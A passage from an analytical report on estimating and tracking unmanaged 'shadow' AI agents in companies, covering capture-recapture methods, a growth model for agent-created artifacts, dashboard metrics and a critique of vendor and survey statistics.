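That interval includes only the luck of the draw. It doesn't allow for the method's assumptions being wrong, and *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), a study that estimates deaths in Gaza, lists four of them:

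- The population is closed, meaning that nothing joins or leaves it between the two counts.
- Every member has the same chance of getting onto a given list, and that chance is well above zero.
- Being on one list doesn't affect the chance of being on the other.
- Nobody makes mistakes when matching the lists.

All four assumptions are hard to meet when monitoring agents. Agents and the servers they use come and go, so the two lists should cover the same weeks. If the gateway's list is from October and the device list is from November, every agent that an employee removed in between will reduce the overlap and raise the estimate.

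The second and third assumptions cause more trouble, because the gateway and the device scan are each good at finding different agents. The table shows the average results for a hypothetical company with 100 unmanaged agents that the two sources might find. In every row, each source finds 50 of them.

| How the two sources relate | Unmanaged agents present | On both lists | Seen at least once | Chapman estimate |
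|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each finds any agent half the time, independently | 100 | 25 | 75 | 99 |
| Complementary blind spots | 100 | 16 | 84 | 152 |
| Shared blind spots | 100 | 34 | 66 | 73 |
| As in the first row, plus 20 agents that neither can see | 120 | 25 | 75 | 99 |

In the second row, half the agents use remote tool servers and half use local ones. The gateway finds 80% of the remote group and 20% of the local group, and the device scan does the reverse. Together they miss only 16 agents, but the small overlap inflates the estimate of missed agents to 68. The raw count of 84 is much closer to the true total of 100 than the estimated total of 152.

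In the third row, both sources find 80% of the well-known products and 20% of the home-made scripts. They tend to find the same agents, so the overlap is large and the estimate is too low. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* describes a similar problem in hospitals, where the doctors who code a diagnosis often also report the case to other databases.

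A company could have both problems at once, and the errors might or might not partly cancel. With only two lists, it can't check directly. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, which compares estimates of workplace deaths with the number in four registers, cites earlier work for the claim that neither independence nor equal chances can be tested directly.

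The last row contains agents that run on unmanaged personal phones and laptops and don't use the gateway. They never appear on either list, so they can't affect the estimate. The 147 in the earlier example is therefore an estimate of only the agents within reach of the company's sensors, and it excludes an employee's private assistant running outside that reach.

Matching errors are easy to make because the sources describe agents differently. The gateway might list "Ana, `tools.example.com`" while the device scan lists "Ana, `python.exe`". If the team misses five of the 20 shared agents, the estimate rises from 147 to 193. If it wrongly matches five extra pairs, perhaps by comparing only the users' names, the estimate falls to 119.

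*"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) gives an example of this kind of error. It tested Chapman's formula by estimating how often files in a computer-checked proof use material from other files, where the true number was known to be 74,660. With a simple matching program, the 95% interval was 90,654 to 91,930. False matches had made the estimate about 22% too high, and the huge sample made the interval narrow despite the error.

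In small samples, a difference of one agent in the overlap between lists can change the estimate greatly. If one list of a department's agents has six entries, another has five, and one agent appears on both, Chapman's formula gives an estimated total of 20 agents. The estimate falls to 13 if two agents appear on both lists and rises to 41 if none do. A company should therefore estimate the total for the whole organisation and not rank its departments.

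The French review strongly recommends using at least three sources, because checking whether two are independent requires a third. A company could use its list of consent grants as the third source. Suppose the list contains 40 unmanaged agents, and the device scan has found 20 of them. If the gateway has found 12 of those 20 but only 4 of the other 20, the scan and the gateway are probably finding the same easily detected agents, and the two-source estimate is likely to be too low.

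Better still, the company can make one of the sources a random sample. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) discusses this approach for counting disease cases, using a random sample from a register as an "anchor stream". A company with 5,000 laptops could choose 200 at random and have a technician examine each one closely. Because the laptops are chosen at random, the result doesn't depend on what the gateway or the scan found.

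If the technician finds 12 unmanaged agents and the monitoring had already found seven of them, coverage on laptops is about 58%. The 95% interval is roughly 28% to 85%, so the audit would have to be much larger to show a modest improvement from one quarter to the next. Close examination is also more intrusive than a routine scan, so the company should include it in the privacy notice. But of these methods, only a random audit can find kinds of agents on company laptops that every sensor misses.

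Without an audit, the two-source estimate is more useful as a warning than as a number for the quarterly report. *What Prediction Markets Can See* likewise treats its own estimate as a diagnostic, not a population total.

### Whether unapproved tools could multiply

A stable managed share can hide rapid growth in unmanaged agents. If a company goes from 150 managed and 100 unmanaged agents to 300 managed and 200 unmanaged, the share stays at 60% while the number of unmanaged agents doubles. Canale and Soulis argue in *Detecting Shadow AI* that agents could make this growth much faster because an agent can create new tools by itself.

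Their model counts unapproved artifacts, which include scripts, automations and MCP servers as well as agents. It starts with ordinary shadow IT, the unapproved software that employees adopt themselves. If $A_t$ employees are adopting tools in month $t$, each at a rate $\kappa$, and the organisation retires a fraction $\delta$ of the stock each month, the stock $S_t$ changes as follows:

$$S_{t+1} = (1-\delta)S_t + \kappa A_t$$

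Once all $N$ employees are doing this, the stock levels off at $\kappa N/\delta$. If 1,000 employees each adopted a tool every 20 months and 5% of tools were retired each month, the stock would level off at 1,000 tools.

For agents, Canale and Soulis replace $\kappa$ with a larger rate $\rho$, since an agent makes it easy to build a tool. They also assume that a fraction $\phi$ of the artifacts are themselves agentic and create further artifacts at a monthly rate $\sigma$:

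$$X_{t+1} = (1-\delta+\sigma\phi)X_t + \rho A_t$$

If $\sigma\phi$ is smaller than $\delta$, the stock $X_t$ still levels off, at $\rho N/(\delta-\sigma\phi)$. If $\sigma\phi$ is larger, artifacts reproduce faster than the organisation retires them and the stock grows exponentially. (If the two are equal, it grows without limit in a straight line.)

In one of Canale and Soulis's illustrations, each employee's agent creates an artifact every two months and the artifacts reproduce at 10% a month. With a retirement rate of 5%, the stock would grow by 5% a month and double in about 14 months even if employees created nothing more. Raising the retirement rate to 15% stops the exponential growth, but the stock still settles at ten artifacts per employee, ten times the level for ordinary shadow IT. Canale and Soulis conclude that a company also has to slow the creation of artifacts, for example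 by giving agents fewer privileges or offering approved alternatives.

The model is unsuitable for forecasting because Canale and Soulis chose the values to show how it behaves and know of no measurement of $\sigma$. Agents write scripts, but that doesn't show that those scripts create more scripts without a person involved. The exponential growth follows from the form of the equation, which leaves out limits such as computing budgets and the number of useful tasks. Canale and Soulis don't claim that any organisation is above the threshold today.

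Still, two of the model's parameters are worth measuring. A company can estimate $\delta$ by checking how many of last month's unmanaged agents and scripts have gone, whether the team removed them or people stopped using them. It has to confirm that the sensors haven't just stopped detecting them. A company with continuous telemetry could also start to estimate $\sigma$ by recording which program created each new script or MCP entry, and whether an agent had created that program. No one seems to have even a rough figure from a single company now.

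### Measures to report beside the share

The number of unmanaged agents belongs next to the managed share, for the reason above. The portal's share of MCP requests is also useful to include. The dashboard that Gerstenhaber and Johnson describe shows total MCP requests, users and servers over a chosen period, and separates portal traffic from direct connections. It also lists the busiest servers outside the portal, and it makes sense to review them in that order.

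The team has to check what the dashboard counts before calculating the portal's share. When an employee's agent calls a tool through the portal, it creates two MCP requests, one from the laptop to the portal and one from the portal to the tool server. Suppose agents make 900 calls through the portal and 100 direct calls, so the correct share is 90%. If the gateway logs both requests and counts the first as a direct connection, the share comes out at 900 of 1,900, or 47%. If the company hasn't routed the portal's outgoing calls through the gateway, which is optional, the dashboard could show no portal traffic. A test with a few known calls would reveal either problem, and excluding connections to the portal's hostname from the direct count would fix the first.

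The portal's share of calls can rise, even when measured correctly, without any increase in portal traffic. If the portal handles 600 calls a day and direct calls fall from 400 to 100 after a new blocking rule, its share rises from 60% to 86%. Portal calls haven't increased, so the blocked employees have either stopped using those tools or switched to a route the gateway can't monitor. The team should therefore look at both counts as well as the share.

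The time from first sighting to decision measures the security team's own work. It starts when a sensor first finds an agent and ends when somebody approves, blocks or removes it. Microsoft's Shadow AI page lists the dates of an agent's first access, most recent activity and last detection, but each entry covers a whole product. If one employee tried OpenClaw in May and another installed it in November, the first-access date would still be in May. The team therefore needs its own record of each case, including the date of the decision.

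This measure has to include undecided cases. Suppose the team found ten agents 40 days ago and decided on five of them after 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 days. The median for those five is four days, but the other five employees have been waiting for more than a month. It is more accurate to report that half the cases were decided within 14 days. The lists of pending requests and ownerless agents in Agent 365 can show where undecided cases are accumulating.

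### How registering idle agents raises the share

A team can raise its managed share without dealing with any unmanaged agents. For example, a company with 120 managed agents and 40 unmanaged ones has a managed share of 75%. If it registers 80 more agents that nobody uses, such as old demonstrations and templates, its share rises to 83.3% (200 of 240), but the same 40 unmanaged agents are still running.

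Microsoft defines "Total agents" in its Agent Map as all the agents that people in the organisation could activate, use or share, whether or not anyone does. The Microsoft registry also includes agents built by Microsoft and its partners. A company that divides by this total might see its share of managed agents improve simply because a vendor has added to the catalogue.

Counting only active agents in both the numerator and the denominator removes most of the effect. Agent Map can filter out inactive agents, but only for smaller organisations. (Microsoft's page gives the limit as 4,000 agents in one place and 4,000 users in another.) A team could still inflate its share by scheduling one trivial prompt a month for each idle agent, so it is worth requiring several uses or at least one real user before counting an agent as active.

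Agents that are registered but not managed are harder to catch. The company could add all 40 unmanaged agents to its inventory with an owner's name and no controls, then report that 100% are managed. To detect this, someone outside the team could check a random 20 of the agents reported as managed each quarter, ask each owner whether they know about the agent, and test whether its controls block an action they are supposed to block.

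The activity rule leaves out idle agents that still have live credentials, so the company should count them separately. Retiring them won't raise the managed share, but it is often the quickest job on the list.

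## What surveys and telemetry say about unmanaged agents

Nobody appears to publish the managed share for a representative group of companies, so a company that has worked out its own can't easily compare it with others'. Vendors and researchers publish many related percentages, but several measure something different from what their headlines suggest.

### Finding an unknown agent

*Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) is a survey of IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. 68% of respondents reported high confidence in their visibility into agents. But 82% had discovered at least one agent or workflow in the past year that security or IT hadn't known about, and 65% had experienced an agent-related incident.

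According to the press release from the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), 418 people answered the survey online in January 2026. Token Security, which sells software for discovering and controlling agents, paid for it and helped write the questionnaire. The Alliance's analysts interpreted the answers.

In the survey, 82% of respondents reported discovering previously unknown agents in their enterprises over a year. The press release's headline describes these enterprises as having unknown agents, but the agents they reported had already been found.

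If the same people answered both questions, at least half must have reported both high visibility and a surprise discovery (68 + 82 − 100 = 50). The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) attributes this to misplaced confidence. It argues that many companies know enough about their agents for daily operations but not enough to be sure their controls cover every agent.

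That may be right, but the two answers don't contradict each other. High visibility needn't be complete, and a company needs some visibility to discover an unknown agent. The security chief of a company that installed a scanner in September and found 30 unregistered agents in October could truthfully give both answers in January. A company with no scanner might be among the 18% that found nothing.

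The 82% figure is also a poor measure of how many agents go unnoticed. If each new agent independently had a 1% chance of going unregistered, a company that added 171 agents in a year would have an 82% chance of having at least one unregistered agent. The 41% of respondents who made such discoveries several times are better evidence of a continuing problem, though even they could have found only two agents out of hundreds.

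The Alliance's published summaries don't show how often respondents found the agents through their own monitoring, which would support their confidence, or after something went wrong, which would undermine it.

The incident figure varies between surveys. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), released five days before the Token Security press release, gives the results of a survey commissioned by Zenity, another vendor of agent security. In that survey, 47% of respondents had had a security incident involving an agent in the past year, and 53% of organisations had had agents exceed their intended permissions.

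The gap between 65% and 47% is too large to be chance, because the sampling error for 418 randomly chosen people is only about five points either way. Different questions or different respondents probably explain most of it. In the Token Security survey, everyone who reported an incident also reported some business impact, most often data exposure (61%). That 100% figure suggests that respondents left out minor incidents or that the question discouraged them from answering "none".

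*Detecting Shadow AI* cites a much lower figure from IBM's 2025 breach study, in which one in five organisations reported a breach involving shadow AI. IBM counted breaches, which are usually more serious than incidents, and included only organisations that had suffered a breach of some kind.

### Tools without oversight

Telemetry, the data that a product collects as it runs, doesn't depend on what survey respondents know. Reco, which sells software for finding and governing AI tools, reports in *The State of Agent Security 2026* (2026) that four in five AI tools operate with no IT oversight. Lagonsin (2026) adds in *Four in five AI tools lack IT oversight, Reco finds* that the data came from 62 large enterprises in sectors such as finance and healthcare. In the same data, 79% of third-party applications were authorised, so the AI tools seem to have received much less review than other software.

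Reco counted AI tools, which according to SC Media's *Shadow AI surges as 80% of employee AI tools evade IT oversight* include browser extensions and MCP servers. Many of these tools aren't agents. If Reco counted each product once, an extension with one user would count as much as an approved assistant with 5,000 users.

Reco also reports 414 unsanctioned AI tools per 1,000 employees at small and midsize firms. It is hard to see how a sample of 62 large enterprises could produce that figure, and neither Reco's page nor the press coverage gives the number of smaller firms it is based on.

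Reco examined 500 published MCP servers, which provide tools for agents, and found that 62% could both read local data and reach the internet. Two in five of the servers could do both and also run commands. Infosecurity Magazine's *Four in Five AI Tools Run with No IT Oversight* misreports this as 62% of agents having all three abilities.

### MCP servers on developers' machines

Snyk's *What nearly 10,000 developer environments reveal about agentic development risk* (June 2026) is more relevant to shadow MCP. Snyk, which sells security tools for software developers, found that 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server installed and 43% used two or more AI coding environments.

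This is decent evidence that MCP is common among developers who use Snyk's tools. It doesn't show how many of the servers lacked approval, because servers that employers installed would count too. The figure covers configured servers, which may not be in use.

Canale and Soulis slightly overstate their source in *Detecting Shadow AI* when they cite Snyk for MCP servers "found" on developer machines outside the central inventory. Snyk wrote only that servers "may be installed" there.

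Snyk also reports that 1 in 12 developers with MCP servers had a high or critical security finding, which is about 4% of all the developers. Readers could easily misread the same figure on the download page for the full report, *Inside the Agentic Development Supply Chain*, as 1 in 12 of all the developers, which would be about twice as many.

### Where "a third of the AI footprint" comes from

Canale and Soulis also repeat Snyk's claim that security programmes detect roughly a third of their organisation's AI footprint. The claim comes from Snyk's press release of 3 August 2026, *Enterprises Are Blind to Two-Thirds of Their Own AI Attack Surface*.

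The arithmetic appears in Virtualization Review's *Snyk Finds Agentic AI Stacks Outgrowing Model Inventories* (2026). Snyk scanned about 1.39 million code repositories belonging to 3,044 customer accounts. It found an average of 0.080 AI models per repository, and 0.241 AI components once it also counted frameworks, MCP servers, databases, datasets and supporting tools:

$$\frac{0.080}{0.241} \approx 33\%$$

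The one-third figure is the share of components that are models. In its claim about visibility, Snyk assumes that security teams list their models and nothing else, but it doesn't report comparing any team's actual inventory with its scan.

For example, a small application might have one model, one agent framework and one database. By Snyk's reasoning, the company's security team sees a third of it, even if the team has reviewed all three parts. The ratio is a good reason to list more than models, but it isn't a sound way to estimate how many agents a company has missed.

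### The 29% of employees

Microsoft's post *80% of Fortune 500 use active AI Agents* (February 2026) reported that 29% of employees had turned to unsanctioned AI agents for work. The post promotes Microsoft's *Cyber Pulse* report, which gives the same figure. The report's footnotes lead to a survey of 1,725 data security leaders that the research agency Hypothesis Group conducted for Microsoft in July and August 2025.

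Microsoft's *Unifying Data Protection and AI Innovation* (2026), the report on that survey, says the respondents were senior decision-makers at companies with at least 500 employees, so the 29% is presumably their estimate of what their staff do. The report includes neither the figure nor the question behind it. The leaders were also in a poor position to answer, since employees rarely disclose the agents they use without permission.

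The 80% in the post's title comes from telemetry on agents that were built with two Microsoft products and that Microsoft can already see. Microsoft counted an agent as active if it was in production and had been used at least once in 28 days, so a single agent used once could put a company in the 80%.

Verizon, which sells security services, published a higher figure in May. Its press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), puts employee use of unapproved "shadow AI" at 45%. But the underlying report, as quoted in National Law Review's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026), gives 45% as the share of employees who regularly use AI, "authorized or not". It also found that 67% of users reach AI services through non-corporate accounts on corporate devices. If these are the same regular users, about 30% of employees do so,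 and most of them are probably using chatbots.

### Sources with less to sell

Two university studies provide a partial check on vendors' claims. Fortune (2025) describes a report by Project NANDA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that workers at more than 90% of companies used personal chatbot accounts for daily tasks, while only 40% of companies had official subscriptions. A company presumably counted toward the 90% even if only a few of its workers did this.

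The University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG surveyed 48,000 people worldwide in 2025. *Detecting Shadow AI* reports that 44% of the employees surveyed admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing their use. KPMG sells advice on AI, but it doesn't sell a scanner. The share of employees who avoided revealing their use is another reason to doubt managers' estimates of how their staff use AI.

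Both studies cover AI in general, and neither counts agents. Canale and Soulis have no commercial scanner to promote, but they leave a field study of how common shadow agents are to future work. No one seems to have independently measured unmanaged agents across companies yet.

### Why the figures can't be averaged

Writing for Akamai, a security and networking company, Gomez (2026) reports in *Shadow AI, Rogue Agents, and Data Leaks* that nearly half of workplace AI conversations use personal accounts.

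According to Shadow AI Watch, a small website, the software vendor Gravitee found in February 2026 that 47% of deployed agents were not actively monitored or secured. This is one of the few percentages that refer to agents themselves. It comes from surveys of 750 executives and 919 technical staff, so it depends on what they knew about their agents. The 47% may also include agents that everyone knew about but nobody monitored.

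| Figure | What it counts | Sample | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82% found an unknown agent; 65% had an incident | Respondents, answering for their organisations | 418 IT and security professionals, January 2026 | Cloud Security Alliance, for Token Security |
| 47% had an incident | Respondents | Survey published in April 2026 | Cloud Security Alliance, for Zenity |
| 80% had no IT oversight | AI tools | 62 large enterprises, published in August 2026 | Reco |
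| 50.8% had an MCP server | Developers | Nearly 10,000 environments, published in June 2026 | Snyk |
| "A third" of the footprint | Models as a share of AI components in code | 3,044 customer accounts, June 2026 | Snyk |
| 29% used unsanctioned agents | Employees, probably as their security leaders see them | 1,725 leaders, July–August 2025 | Microsoft |
| 45% used AI regularly | Employees, with or without approval | Corporate devices, published in May 2026 | National Law Review, quoting Verizon |
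| Nearly half used personal accounts | Workplace AI conversations | Published in August 2026 | Gomez, for Akamai |
| 47% lacked active monitoring or security | Agents | 750 executives and 919 technical staff, published in February 2026 | Shadow AI Watch, on Gravitee's surveys |
| 44% broke AI policy | Employees, by their own account | 48,000 people, 2025 | Melbourne and KPMG, in *Detecting Shadow AI* |
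| Over 90% had workers on personal accounts | Companies | Published in 2025 | MIT, in Fortune |

The same company could report very different figures depending on what it counts. Suppose it has 1,000 employees, of whom 540 use one of two approved agent products and another 60 use one of eight unapproved ones. Then 80% of its agent products are unapproved, but only 6% of its employees use an unapproved product. If each user's installation counts as one agent, 90% of its agents could be managed. If the security team discovered one of the 60 last spring, the company would also count among the 82%.

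All of these numbers are correct for the same company. Averaging the 80%, the 6% and a "yes" counted as 100% would give 62%, which doesn't measure anything. The table also has no counts of flows, so it can't show how much agent traffic goes to unapproved destinations.

### Who ends up in the data

Telemetry from a discovery product covers only the companies that use it, and they may well differ from other companies. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 companies have a serious problem with unmanaged agents. If 40% of those 100 buy a discovery product, and 10% of the other 900 do, the vendor has 130 customers, of whom 40 (31%) have a serious problem. The vendor could accurately report 31% for its customers, even though the rate across all 1,000 companies is 10%.

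The bias can also go the other way. Companies that pay to monitor their agents may be more careful than most, which would make the vendor's customers look better than average. An outsider can't tell from the customers' data alone which effect is stronger, and adding similar customers doesn't help. Snyk's sample of 1.39 million repositories gives precise averages for its own customers, but its size doesn't show that those customers are typical.

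The rate also depends on which customer accounts are counted. Snyk found an agent framework or an MCP server in 1,004 accounts, which is 33% of the 3,044 it scanned successfully but 46.9% of the 2,142 where it detected any AI. The developer study also includes early adopters of Snyk's product for securing coding agents, who are presumably keener on agents than most developers.

Surveys have a milder version of the same problem, because people who have just dealt with an agent incident are probably more willing to answer questions about agent security.

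### Measures repeated over time

A biased sample can still reveal a trend if the bias stays the same. Three companies have published the same measure more than once:

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI users who use personal AI apps | 78% | 47%, about a year later | Netskope |
| AI users with organisation-managed accounts | 25% | 62%, about a year later | Netskope |
| Employees using personal credentials for AI at work, according to security leaders | 53% in 2024 | 58% in 2025 | Microsoft |
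| Employees using personal devices for AI at work, according to security leaders | 48% in 2024 | 57% in 2025 | Microsoft |
| Customer accounts with an agent framework or MCP server | 28.4% in late 2025 | 33% in June 2026 | Snyk |

Netskope, which sells a secure web gateway, reports a decline, while Microsoft reports an increase. Netskope's figures are better evidence of what people did, because they come from traffic rather than executives' impressions. Microsoft also extended its survey to ten countries in the latest round, so some of its increase may come from the new respondents. However, Netskope's customers have bought a product that can block personal accounts, so use of those accounts may have fallen less elsewhere.

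Even in Netskope's data, where the share of AI app users with personal apps fell from 78% to 47%, the number of such users rose, because the average organisation's total number of AI app users tripled over the same year. An organisation that started with 100 users would have gone from 78 with personal apps to 141, an increase of about 80%.

The decline may also have ended. *Netskope says downstream AI data breaches are surging* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on Netskope's next study, which covered a subset of its customers up to July 2026. Use of personal apps levelled off around March and then rose slightly. Of the AI users studied, 30% used only personal apps and 14% used both kinds, so 44% used personal apps.

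Snyk's series is the only one of the three about agents, and its two samples don't match. The first edition, *2026 State of Agentic AI Adoption* (2026), found 0.24 models per repository in more than 500 scans. The second edition, six months later, found 0.080. Companies are unlikely to have removed two-thirds of their models in that time, so the second edition must include many accounts that use less AI. The rise from 28.4% to 33% therefore can't show how fast agents spread.

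Surveys of agent use can go out of date quickly. In Netskope's July study, 75% of organisations used Claude Code and 58% used OpenAI's Codex, up from less than 1% for each a year earlier. Microsoft's survey of security leaders dates from that earlier summer, so its 29% figure comes from a time when hardly any of the organisations in Netskope's study used either agent.

Netskope's count of remote MCP traffic is the closest thing to a time series on traffic flows. Over ten weeks, the number of users rose by 250% and the number of transactions by 375%, so the average user made about 36% more transactions. Lagonsin doesn't give the starting numbers, so the growth could be from a very small base. The figures also don't separate approved servers from unapproved ones, so some of the growth could come from companies that moved their employees to an approved portal.
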